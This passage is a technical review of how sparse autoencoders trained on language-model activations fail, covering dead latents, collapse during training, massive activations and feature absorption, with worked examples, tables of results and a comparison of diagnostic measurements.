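The simplest version, with p fixed at 0 and s at 1, explained less than 1% of the variance at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba language model, and 97% of its latents were dead. Each latent's activation was limited to 1, the maximum of a cosine, and about 80 latents fired per token. Because the decoder directions had length 1, the reconstruction could reach a length of only about 80 even with all the directions aligned, while a typical activation vector had a length of 407. Fixed decoder lengths prevent runaway shrinking only if the activations are free to grow.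 Learning s raised explained variance to 45%, but 76% of latents were still dead. Learning p as well solved the problem.

Naihin and Stambler then gave each latent its own exponent and scale, which caused a winner-take-all cascade at layer 27. They explain it as follows:

1. All exponents start at 0 and all scales at 64, so the activations are too small to reconstruct vectors about 407 long.
2. Some latents happen to get slightly larger gradients and raise their exponents sooner. Going from 0 to 0.1 multiplies a latent's score on a typical vector by 1.8.
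3. The higher scores raise the bar that other latents must clear to be among the largest in the batch.
4. Latents that fall below the bar stop firing and get no gradient from the reconstruction.

Around step 5,500, about 43,000 of the 65,536 latents died within 500 steps. By the end, 83% were dead, even though the researchers used AuxK. Explained variance was still 72%, so it was a poor indicator of how many latents had died.

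Almost 11,000 latents survived the cascade, and the same few did not fire on every input. With about 80 active per token, each surviving latent fired on 0.7% of tokens on average. The cascade is better evidence of competition killing many latents than of a complete collapse in latent use.

To prevent the cascade, Naihin and Stambler made each exponent the sum of a shared value and an individual offset. The shared value adjusts the scale for all latents together before their offsets diverge much. With this change, only 0.4% of latents were dead and explained variance was 77%.

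Ordinary SAEs can also waste live latents on the length of the activation vector. At layer 18 of the same model, the ordinary SAE had 64,450 live latents, of which 55,789 had no close match in the cosine-scored SAE. About 86% of the activations of these unmatched latents fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, compared with the 25% expected if length had no effect.

The ordinary and cosine-scored SAEs both explained about 77% of the variance. But when the researchers used the single best latent to detect a labelled concept, accuracy averaged 67% for the ordinary SAE and 81% for the cosine-scored one. The ordinary SAE's use of its latents seems to have partly collapsed, with thousands of them responding to much the same property.

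The unmatched latents may also carry information that the eight concept-detection tasks don't cover. About a fifth of the latents in each kind of SAE were interpretable, as rated by language models. The cosine-scored SAEs lost their advantage in the deeper layers of models that use LayerNorm, a different way of rescaling activations.

### What massive activations can hide

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector, usually on a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined ten language models and found that massive activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction.

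TopK SAEs reconstructed this direction with a group of 38 to 106 latents, about 1% of the live ones. The group was different in almost every training run. These latents also dominated the ranking of latents by importance to the language model. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The main direction alone accounts for about 99.89% of the total, so a single latent that reconstructed it perfectly could explain that much by itself. Explained variance would therefore barely fall if every other latent failed.

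The measurements don't show that this happened. The SAEs reconstructed the remaining variance better than PCA with 64 components, which would be hard if they used the same 64 latents on every input. In Llama, the latents that reconstruct the main direction fire almost only on the first token.

The proposed remedy is to remove the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside the main direction fell by about a third. Initializing one latent along the main direction is less effective. On GPT-2, it reduced the typical group from 65 latents to one but made the rest of the reconstruction worse.

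### A sudden loss of reconstruction

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* describes the best-documented collapse during training. In these SAEs, a latent's activation can be positive or negative, so one latent can represent two opposite features. A latent fires when its gate value is outside an interval around zero bounded by learned thresholds. For SmolLM3-3B, a small open language model, the researchers usually kept the thresholds fixed for the first 80,000 of 450,000 training steps.

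On the residual stream at layer 18, most of the SAEs with 32,768 latents collapsed. These are four consecutive settings from one series of runs, where an R² of 1 is a perfect reconstruction and a negative R² is worse than always outputting the mean:

| Sparsity penalty | L0 | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00038 | 113 | 0.80 |
| 0.00060 | 72 | −0.52 |
| 0.00096 | 48 | 0.94 |
| 0.00153 | 36 | −1.20 |

L0 falls steadily while the reconstruction fails, recovers and fails again. The effect on the language model can also look mild. In the run with an R² of −0.52, inserting the reconstruction into SmolLM3-3B still recovered 86% of the performance lost by zeroing the activations.

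The researchers compared each run's reconstruction loss with its typical value in an earlier window. They called a run collapsed if its final R² was below 0.5, or if the loss was more than 10 times the earlier value on over 10% of later steps. They called a run degraded if the loss was more than 3 times the earlier value on over 25% of later steps.

The setting that best separated the two outcomes concerned dead latents. The training procedure resampled them every 12,500 steps, which gave them new weights but normally left their thresholds alone. In some runs, it also reset the thresholds to their starting value. Two comparisons match in width, starting threshold and the 80,000-step freeze:

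| Latents | Starting threshold | Threshold resets | Runs | Collapsed | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.5 | No | 24 | 17 | 0 |
| 32,768 | 0.5 | Yes | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 16,384 | 0.001 | No | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 0.001 | Yes | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Across all recorded settings, 80 of the 108 runs without resets collapsed, and none of the 72 with resets did. Some of the records are incomplete. Those for the wider SAEs with resets in the table stop at 200,000 steps. In the two of these runs that degraded, the loss showed a sustained rise only at the very end, so longer training might have made them worse.

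Learning the thresholds seems to be the trigger. In the 24 wider runs without resets, the loss typically began to rise 8 steps after the thresholds were unfrozen. But in the narrower SAEs without resets, it began to rise only after 40,000 to 130,000 steps. New runs collapsed whether the thresholds were frozen for 0, 40,000 or 80,000 steps, and whether the auxiliary loss weight was 0.3 or 1. Ordinary gated SAEs, which don't learn thresholds of this kind, stayed stable in all 24 runs on the same activations.

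The paper concludes that the instability enters through the dead latents. That would explain why resetting their thresholds helps, but it doesn't fit the timing well. While the thresholds are frozen, resetting them to their starting value changes nothing. The freeze ends at step 80,000, and the next resampling comes at step 87,500, thousands of steps after the loss typically starts to rise. Resets could therefore help a run recover, but it is hard to see how they could prevent the initial rise. Testing every combination of width, starting threshold and resets could help separate the causes, but the researchers have not yet done this.

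The number of dead latents doesn't explain the collapse either. At an L0 of about 64, roughly 40% of latents were dead in the wider sign-aware SAEs, whose average R² was about zero. The ordinary gated SAEs of the same width had more dead latents, about 57%, but their R² was at least 0.99.

### What current recipes prevent

Fixing decoder lengths prevents runaway rescaling under an L1 penalty, and TopK removes the incentive for it. Naihin and Stambler train their ordinary SAEs with a standard recipe that combines fixed decoder lengths with BatchTopK, a form of TopK. The recipe also includes AuxK and starts the decoder bias at the geometric median, which protects against a constant offset.

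None of this stops latents from competing over length, and the cascade at layer 27 happened under the same recipe with a modified encoder. Adding learnable parameters to the latents can therefore bring back a failure that the recipe normally avoids.

Some SAEs also still suddenly lose their ability to reconstruct activations. The researchers trained the sign-aware SAEs at six places in two language models. The SAEs collapsed at only one of them, and resetting the thresholds prevented collapse there. But learned thresholds may not be the only cause, since *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that one training run of an ordinary gated SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B diverged.

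## How does feature absorption arise, and how is it measured?

When one feature occurs only together with another, feature absorption makes an SAE's code sparser without worsening the reconstruction. This lowers the training loss, so successful training can produce absorption.

### The absorbed solution

In the two-feature example, the parent "starts with S" is present in 25% of inputs and the child "snake" in 5%. The correct SAE keeps their directions separate, but the absorbed SAE mixes them:

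| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | parent − child | parent |
| Child latent | √2 × child | (parent + child)/√2 |

On a word such as "sun", the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent stays silent, as in the correct SAE. On "snake", where the activation vector is parent + child, the parent latent's pre-activation is now 1 − 1 = 0, so it doesn't fire. The child latent fires at √2 and adds:

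√2 × (parent + child)/√2 = parent + child

This is the whole activation vector, so the reconstruction is still exact.

| | Correct SAE | Absorbed SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire on "snake" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations on "snake" | 2 | 1.41 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of activations | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Explained variance | 100% | 100% |
| Share of S words on which the parent latent fires | 100% | 80% |

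The absorbed SAE looks worse only in the last row, and computing that row requires knowing which words start with S. The parent latent fails to activate on a fifth of the words that start with S, but every word that activates it starts with S, so a researcher who looks only at those words would label it "starts with S".

The L1 penalty therefore favours the wrong solution here, and other sparsity rules can do the same. In a JumpReLU SAE with a fixed penalty of λ per active latent, absorption reduces the penalty on "snake" from 2λ to λ. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can reconstruct "snake" exactly only with the absorbed solution. With k = 2, both solutions reconstruct everything, so TopK favours neither.

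### A continuous path to absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without worsening reconstruction. They consider a family of SAEs in which a parameter δ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The parent latent's encoder direction is parent − δ × child, and the child latent's decoder direction is child + δ × parent. The other two directions stay correct.

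When both features are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. Their contributions add up to:

(1 − δ) × parent + (child + δ × parent) = parent + child

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. The average sum of activations is:

P(parent alone) + (2 − δ) × P(parent and child)

This falls steadily as δ rises, as long as the child feature ever occurs. In the two-feature example, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

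The proof doesn't hold the decoder directions at length 1. The child latent's decoder direction has length √(1 + δ²), so part of the saving comes from the rescaling that fixed lengths are meant to prevent. With the length fixed at 1, the child latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²), and the sum of activations on "snake" becomes:

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls throughout, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. The decrease is smaller, but gradient descent can still move from the correct solution to the absorbed one without the loss rising at any point.

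The proof covers only perpendicular features of constant strength and this one family of SAEs, so it can't rule out a different solution with a lower loss. In the experiment with four artificial features, though, training reached the predicted pattern. The parent latent's encoder direction gained a negative component along the child feature, while its decoder direction stayed correct. The child latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the parent and child feature directions. The latents for the two independent features were unaffected.

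### Partial absorption

Real features vary in strength, so Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a parent feature whose strength varied around 1. These are some of the resulting activations:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

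In partial absorption, the parent latent still fires when the child feature is present, but more weakly, because the child latent carries part of the parent feature. The numbers in the table are consistent with a child latent that adds about 0.78 of the parent direction for each unit of the child direction. The parent latent supplies the remaining 0.22 or 0.12. When the parent's strength is only 0.75, the child latent adds slightly too much, and the parent latent doesn't fire because it can't subtract the excess.

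Partial absorption is easy to confuse with shrinkage, since both make activations too low. L1 shrinkage lowers a latent's activation by the same amount wherever the latent fires alone, whereas partial absorption lowers the parent latent's activation only on inputs with the child feature.

Absorption doesn't need a strict hierarchy either. In another experiment, the child feature occurred without the parent 5% of the time. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 and the child latent at 1.05, so the child latent carried about a third of the parent feature. When the child occurred alone, its latent fired at 0.95 and added about 0.30 of the absent parent feature. These rare cases limit the benefit of absorption, but a stronger sparsity penalty can outweigh them. In a similar experiment with four times the L1 weight, the parent latent was completely silent whenever both features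 were present.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. They used 12 perpendicular features and k = 2. The parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of inputs. Inputs contained 2.14 features on average, so k = 2 was too small for every feature to have its own active latent. With absorption, the 24% of inputs that contain both parent and child need one fewer active latent, which lowers the average number needed to 1.90. The experiment shows that TopK rules can cause absorption when k is slightly too small, but it didn't include a k large enough for every feature.

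### Tied weights

The absorbed solution requires each latent to have different encoder and decoder directions, so it is impossible if the encoder and decoder share their weights (tied weights). To stay inactive on "snake", a parent latent needs a negative component along the child direction in its encoder direction. With tied weights, its decoder direction has the same component, so the latent would wrongly subtract some of the child direction when it fires on "sun" or any other S word.

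Tied SAEs recovered all the features in the four-feature experiment. They also recovered all ten features in a nine-dimensional space, although the reconstruction was no longer exact.

Tying works only if the SAE has enough latents. In a test with 20 features and only five latents, a parent feature without a latent of its own became mixed into the latents of its two children. Tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, still had faults that resembled absorption. Researchers can't be sure that an SAE for a language model has enough latents.

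### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model by studying the first letter of a word, a feature whose presence they could check on every input. Most of their tests used Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. Each prompt gave the model a few example words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to name. The researchers took the activation vectors from the position of the new word.

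They trained a linear probe for each letter to use as ground truth. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in activation space separates one class from the rest, such as words that start with S from all other words. They trained the probes on 80% of the words and tested them on the rest. The probes show for which words the first letter can be read from the model's activations, and each probe's direction estimates the true feature direction.

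For each letter, the researchers picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. None of the SAEs matched the probes' average F1 score. In SAEs with a low L0, the latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many words. At a high L0, the latents caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. The best average scores were at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 differed between letters.

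In one example of absorption, from an SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies this word correctly and the model can name its first letter. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead.

The cosine similarity between latent 1085's decoder direction and the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of that for the main S latent. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. In the two-feature example, the child latent's cosine similarity with the parent is 0.71, whereas latent 1085's other content is about eight times as large as its S component, which makes absorption hard to notice from the decoder direction alone.

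The researchers then tested whether the model uses this small component. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much this reduced the difference between the correct letter's score and the average score of the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After they removed the probe direction from latent 1085's contribution, zeroing what remained no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent carries the S feature on this word and that the model relies on it to name the letter.

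### Absorption and feature splitting

In feature splitting, a larger SAE uses several more specific latents to represent a feature that a smaller SAE represents with one. For example, Chanin and colleagues found that a layer 0 SAE with 16,000 latents had one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L".

Feature splitting is fairly harmless because both latents follow a clear rule and together cover the feature. With absorption, a latent seems to cover the whole feature but fails to activate in some cases that nobody could predict from its other activations.

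The researchers separate the two with k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only the k most useful latents. If adding one more latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. For the letter L, going from one latent to two raised the score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, no extra latent added as much as 0.01, so N had not split. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, splitting was more common at lower L0.

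### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption for each letter as follows:

1. Use k-sparse probing to find the main latents for the letter, including any splits.
2. Find the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate how much zeroing each latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. They use integrated gradients, a faster approximation to zeroing the latents one by one.
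4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is then:

number of absorptions / number of words with the letter that the probe classifies correctly

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that any splitting threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 works well, as does any lead from 0.5 to 3.0 in the last step.

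The splitting step can make the method miss absorption when the child feature is common. In the two-feature example, the parent latent alone has an F1 score of 0.89, and adding the child latent raises it to 1. The method would therefore count the child latent as a split and give an absorption rate of zero, although the true share is 20%. The same calculation shows that this can happen whenever the child makes up more than about 6% of the parent's cases. A single word is a far smaller share of the words that start with S, so the method suits spelling better than features with a few large subtypes.

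The rate is also probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb a feature together. The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, the model has copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it gives its answer, so changing the latents at the word has little effect.

Even with this conservative measure, the researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the rate was higher with more latents and with a lower L0, but showed no obvious pattern across layers. They also found absorption in L1-trained SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, so it isn't specific to JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses.

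### The SAEBench version

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) replaced the zeroing test with a measure of how much each latent adds along the probe direction. This measure works at every layer and can detect partial absorption and absorption shared between several latents. The researchers inspected examples by hand and found that one or both of these patterns accounted for most cases in some SAEs.

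Latent i contributes its activation times the overlap between its decoder direction and the probe direction. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A that of the other latents that count as absorbing. If M is smaller than the amount of the probe direction in the original activation vector, the score for that word is:

A / (A + M)

Otherwise, the score is 0. The final result is the average score over all test words that the probe classifies correctly. In the partial absorption example, where the parent latent fires at 0.22, the child latent contributes 0.78 of the parent direction, so the score is 0.78. The original method would not count this case, because the parent latent still fires.

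The method has optional thresholds for how similar an absorbing latent must be to the probe and how large a contribution absorbing latents must make. The settings that Karvonen and colleagues list effectively turn these off, so every latent with a positive contribution counts. Suppose the main latent supplies 0.9 of the S direction, and 20 unrelated latents overlap slightly with the probe and supply 0.01 each. The score is then 0.2/1.1, or 18%, although no latent has absorbed anything. The new version also drops the causal test, so a latent can count as absorbing even if the language model doesn't use its contribution.

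On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found the same trends as the original study. Absorption increased as the number of latents rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and it was lower at a higher L0. Accidental overlaps are unlikely to explain the effect of L0, since more active latents should produce more overlaps and so raise the absorption score.

### How large the rates are

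*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* gives figures for GPT-2 and reports two kinds of absorption. Full absorption requires the main latents to be silent and one other latent to supply at least 40% of the probe direction. Mean absorption also includes partial cases. These are the rates of full absorption for first letters at layer 7, averaged over three or more training runs:

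| SAE | Latents | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 12,288 | 17.0% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| TopK | 24,576 | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| TopK | 49,152 | 25.5% | 17.9% | 16.0% |
| BatchTopK | 12,288 | 20.7% | 28.8% | 32.6% |
| BatchTopK | 24,576 | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| BatchTopK | 49,152 | 19.0% | 16.7% | 33.6% |

A main latent therefore often fails to activate on a tenth to a third of the words it should cover. The trends are less clear than on Gemma-2-2B. In the TopK SAEs, absorption mostly falls as L0 rises, as in the earlier studies, but in the BatchTopK SAEs it mostly rises. Absorption increases steadily with the number of latents only in the TopK SAEs with an L0 of 60.

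The choice of measure can reverse a trend. For the TopK SAE with 24,576 latents, full absorption falls from 22.0% to 17.8% as L0 rises from 60 to 240, but mean absorption rises from 11.6% to 23.1%. At an L0 of 60, mean absorption is lower than full absorption, although it is meant to include more cases. This can happen because an absorbing latent needs a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the probe to count towards the mean, but only 0.025 to count as full absorption. In a published SAE for Mistral-7B, mean absorption is much higher than full absorption, at 66.1% compared with 17.0%.

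Language model size may explain some of the disagreement about L0. Karvonen and colleagues also found different patterns on Pythia-160M, which is close in size to GPT-2 small. They suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling less reliably, and a weak probe direction makes every version of the measure noisier. *Feature Hedging* (2025) notes that SAEBench reports partial absorption separately as an "absorption fraction", which makes it easier to check whether two studies measured the same thing.

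### Beyond first letters

Nearly all of this evidence comes from spelling, which may not be typical. Every word has a first letter, and large SAEs often have latents for individual words, so each first-letter feature has many word latents that could absorb it. Absorption rates for spelling are therefore a poor guide to how often a latent for a concept such as deception or bias would miss cases. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests only work for concepts with reliable labels, and that these are a small part of what a language model represents.

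The proof and the experiments with artificial data show that absorption can lower the training loss whenever one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", so the result isn't specific to spelling. They don't show how often real training leads to absorption.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* tested ten families of related concepts on GPT-2, each with 4 to 16 members. The researchers trained a probe to recognise any member of a family, then looked for family latents that failed to activate on some members. With 24,576 latents, the full absorption rate was 21% to 27% for TopK and 27% to 30% for BatchTopK, similar to or higher than the rates for first letters. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 14 percentage points for TopK.

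This is good evidence that latents outside spelling also have gaps, but some of these gaps may not be absorption in the original sense. The same paper argues that some concept families, such as the months, occupy several dimensions. If a family has no single shared direction, the SAE may need several latents to cover it, and a silent latent doesn't mean another has taken over a general feature. The tests on families also measure contributions along the probe direction rather than effects on the model's answers, so they lack the causal evidence available for "short".

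### Is absorption a legitimate compression?

One can also defend the absorbed code. The word "snake" always starts with S, so a separate signal for S adds no information. In the two-feature example, the absorbed SAE uses fewer active latents without losing information, because the parent feature is present exactly when either latent fires, and anyone who knows both decoder directions can recover it.

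*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* treats a concept as a set of examples, so the inputs that activate a latent form a concept whether or not people have a name for it. On this view, the parent latent has perfectly learned the concept "starts with S but isn't snake" and is wrong only relative to the human label "starts with S".

The experiment on "short" is the best reply to this, because it shows that people didn't create the mismatch by choosing an unnatural label, at least in this case. The language model has an S direction that it uses to name the first letter, and on "short" it uses the component of latent 1085 that lies along this direction. The model therefore treats "short" as an S word, and the exception exists only in the SAE's code.

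Zhang analyses when a compressed code is cheapest, but uses "absorption" for almost the opposite outcome. In the artificial data, each child's direction is the parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length α that is unique to the child. Suppose j children are present at once. A code with one latent per child reconstructs everything and costs λj. A code with only a parent latent costs λ but misses the unique parts, which adds an error of α²j. The parent-only code is cheaper if:

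λ > α² j/(j − 1)

With two children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. With only one child present, the parent-only code never has a lower loss. Zhang calls the parent-only code absorption, but the code with one latent per child is much closer to what Chanin and colleagues mean by the term, because every decoder direction in it includes the parent direction and no latent represents the parent alone.

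In trained TopK SAEs, the switch between the two codes came within one active latent of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang also tested public SAEs for Pythia-160M on families of nouns, such as fruit and its varieties, and measured how much better the SAE's decoder directions matched the family's shared direction than its members' directions. On families not used to develop the measure, its partial rank correlation with the predicted ordering was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. This suggests that sparsity pressure affects how SAEs represent families. But adding a parent or a child direction to the model's activations had the same typical effect on its answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the SAE had separated the two.

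The derivation supports the view that absorption is an efficient response to the training objective. An efficient code isn't necessarily a good description of the language model, because which code has the lowest loss depends on λ, which researchers choose. The same network can therefore seem to have a general feature in one SAE and only specific ones in another.

Recovering an absorbed feature also takes more latents than the two in the artificial example. A researcher would have to find every latent that carries part of the S direction, and a large SAE may have a separate one for each of many words. Training a probe makes these latents easier to find, but the probe already detects the feature without an SAE.

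Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B named for a word by zeroing the main latent for the correct letter and activating the one for another letter. With the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the averages hid that the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since zeroing a letter's main latent has no effect on a word for which that latent was already inactive.

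## Which measurements tell the four failures apart?

The two-feature SAE for "starts with S" and "snake" is small enough that we can break it in each of the four ways and calculate the usual measurements each time.

| State of the SAE | L0 | Squared activation unexplained | Mean L2 ratio | Recall of the parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| Child latent dead | 0.25 | 17% | 0.94 | 100% |
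| Suppression (every activation a tenth too low) | 0.30 | 1% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Collapse (every code zero) | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Absorption | 0.25 | 0% | 1 | 80% |

The unexplained share is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared length of the activation vectors. The mean L2 ratio covers only words that start with S, since every other activation vector is zero. Recall is the share of those words on which the parent latent fires.

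When the child latent is dead, the average squared error is 0.05, or 17% of the total of 0.30. The reconstruction of "snake" has a length of 1, compared with 1.41 for the original, so the mean L2 ratio falls to 0.94.

Neither reconstruction measure distinguishes the absorbed SAE from the correct one. The absorbed SAE has a lower L0, so a researcher who plots reconstruction against sparsity would prefer it.

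The L2 ratio is below 1 both under suppression and when the child latent is dead, so a low ratio doesn't show that activations are too low. The relative reconstruction bias ρ separates the two cases. It is 0.90 under suppression but 1 when the child latent is dead, because in that case rescaling the parent latent's output wouldn't improve the reconstruction.

The sign of absorption is low recall together with a complete reconstruction. Low recall alone isn't specific to absorption either, because recall also falls when the code collapses and would fall if the SAE had no parent latent.

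Reconstruction error doesn't detect absorption, but it is the most dependable measurement available. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six quality tests from SAEBench, partly by following their scores through training. None separated SAEs as clearly and steadily as reconstruction error did. Among four similar SAE designs, each trained from three random starts, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The audit excluded the absorption score because it diagnoses one failure rather than overall quality, so we don't know from the audit how noisy that score is.

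Artificial data allow a more direct check, because every feature is known. *SynthSAEBench* compares each latent's decoder direction with the true feature direction and computes an F1 score for whether the latent fires on the right inputs. In the absorbed SAE, the average similarity of the directions is 0.85 and the average F1 score is 0.94, while the correct SAE scores 1 on both. Suppression leaves both scores at 1, so detecting it also requires measuring activation strength.

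### What each test needs

| Failure | Test | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Count how often each latent fires | The SAE and a large sample of activation vectors |
| Suppression | Compute ρ, or search for better activations with the decoder fixed | The same |
| Collapse | Check L0, firing rates, the effective rank of co-activations and the loss history | The same, plus the training log |
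| Absorption | Compute the absorption rate | Also labelled words, a probe and, in the original version, an intervention on the language model |

Only the measurement in the last row requires choosing a concept in advance. For the other failures, a researcher can test all the latents at once without knowing what any latent represents.

The loss history helps identify sudden collapse. The collapse rule for SmolLM3-3B, for instance, compares a run's loss with its earlier values, which a final checkpoint doesn't contain.

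The effective rank of co-activations measures how varied the combinations of active latents are. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) puts the codes for many inputs into a matrix Z, with one row per input and one column per latent. Each entry of ZᵀZ shows how strongly two latents fire together. The effective rank comes from the same formula that Wang and colleagues apply to activation vectors, with the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ replacing the singular values.

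If the same 64 latents fire on every input, the effective rank can't exceed 64, however many latents the SAE has. If 64 latents all produce the same output, the effective rank is 1. Firing counts wouldn't reveal the second case, because no latent is dead.

A low effective rank doesn't always mean encoder collapse. In SAEs for vision models, *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that the effective rank soon levelled off as k increased, because the encoder kept reusing similar groups of latents. Latents with large activations also dominate the measure. If two latents never fire together but one accounts for 99% of the total squared activation, the effective rank is only 1.06. Massive activations could therefore lower the effective rank even when the rest of the code works normally.

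Absorption can raise the effective rank. In the two-feature example, the effective rank is 1.46 for both the correct SAE and the one with suppression, and 1 when the child latent is dead. It is 1.89 in the absorbed SAE because the two latents no longer fire together. A high effective rank is therefore evidence against collapse but not against absorption.

Detecting absorption may not require a probe. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* applied the absorption test to 36 public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using about 169,000 tokens labeled by first letter, and then tried a simpler count that detects absorption without one. A token counts as absorbed if none of its first letter's main latents fires on it but a more specific latent does. A latent qualifies as more specific if at least half of the tokens it fires on start with that letter.

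The simpler count had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based rate across the TopK SAEs. Also choosing the main latents without the probe, by comparing each latent's average activation on the letter's tokens and on other tokens, raised the correlation to 0.993.

The two rates are highly correlated but can still differ. For a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the simpler count gave 35% and the probe-based test 41%. For a ReLU SAE of the same width with an L0 of 187, they were 3% and 12%. These probe-based figures pool the tokens of all letters, while the simpler count averages over letters, which may explain part of the gap. Like the SAEBench version, both methods leave out the intervention on the language model.

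### A rare latent or a dead one

A latent that doesn't fire on a test sample may represent something the sample doesn't contain. If it doesn't fire on any of N randomly drawn tokens, its firing rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Not firing on 10 million tokens therefore rules out rates above roughly 3 in 10 million, but not lower ones.

This calculation applies only to text like the sample. A latent for Python code might never activate on novels, however many are sampled, so the sample should resemble the SAE's training data.

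Training usually covers many more tokens than any evaluation, so it gives each latent more chances to fire. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, 4,000 times the window they used to identify dead latents. With an ordinary loss, a latent that never fires gets no gradient, so its weights stay at their starting values. Comparing the final weights with the starting ones can identify these latents. This doesn't work with AuxK or resampling, which change the weights of silent latents, and it can't identify latents that learned something and died later. In those cases, the researcher needs a record of when each latent last fired.

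If a latent's largest pre-activation on the test sample is far below the threshold and its pre-activations barely vary, a constant offset may have silenced it. But a latent for a rare feature can also stay far below its threshold until the feature appears, so the largest pre-activation alone can't distinguish the two cases.

### Partial absorption or suppression

Both of these faults make a latent's activation too low on inputs where it does fire, so they can look similar. *From Flat to Hierarchical* trained SAEs on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts, with strengths that varied around 1.5. When the concepts' directions were all perpendicular, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs activated the right latents, but the parent latents' activations were too low whenever a child concept was present. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, so L1 shrinkage can't explain its underestimates.

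Gao and colleagues test for shrinkage by searching for better activations of the same latents, which helps to distinguish shrinkage from partial absorption. If every activation is 0.9 where it should be 1, the search raises it to 1. In the partial absorption example, the parent latent's activation stays at 0.22, because the child latent already supplies the rest of the parent direction and a higher activation would make the reconstruction worse.

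However, a correct SAE would also pass this test. To find partial absorption, a researcher needs an independent estimate of the parent feature's strength, for example from a probe, and can then compare the latent's activation with that estimate on inputs with and without the child feature. Shrinkage lowers the activation on both kinds of input, while partial absorption lowers it only when the child feature is present. An L1-trained SAE can have both faults, in which case the search for better activations corrects only the shrinkage.

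### A missing latent or an absorbed one

When a "starts with S" latent stays silent on an S word, there are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Can a probe read the feature? | Does the reconstruction lack the feature's direction? | Does another latent supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model doesn't represent the feature on this word | No | No, there is nothing to reconstruct | No |
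| The SAE has no latent for the feature on this word | Yes | Yes | No |
| Absorption | Yes | No | Yes |

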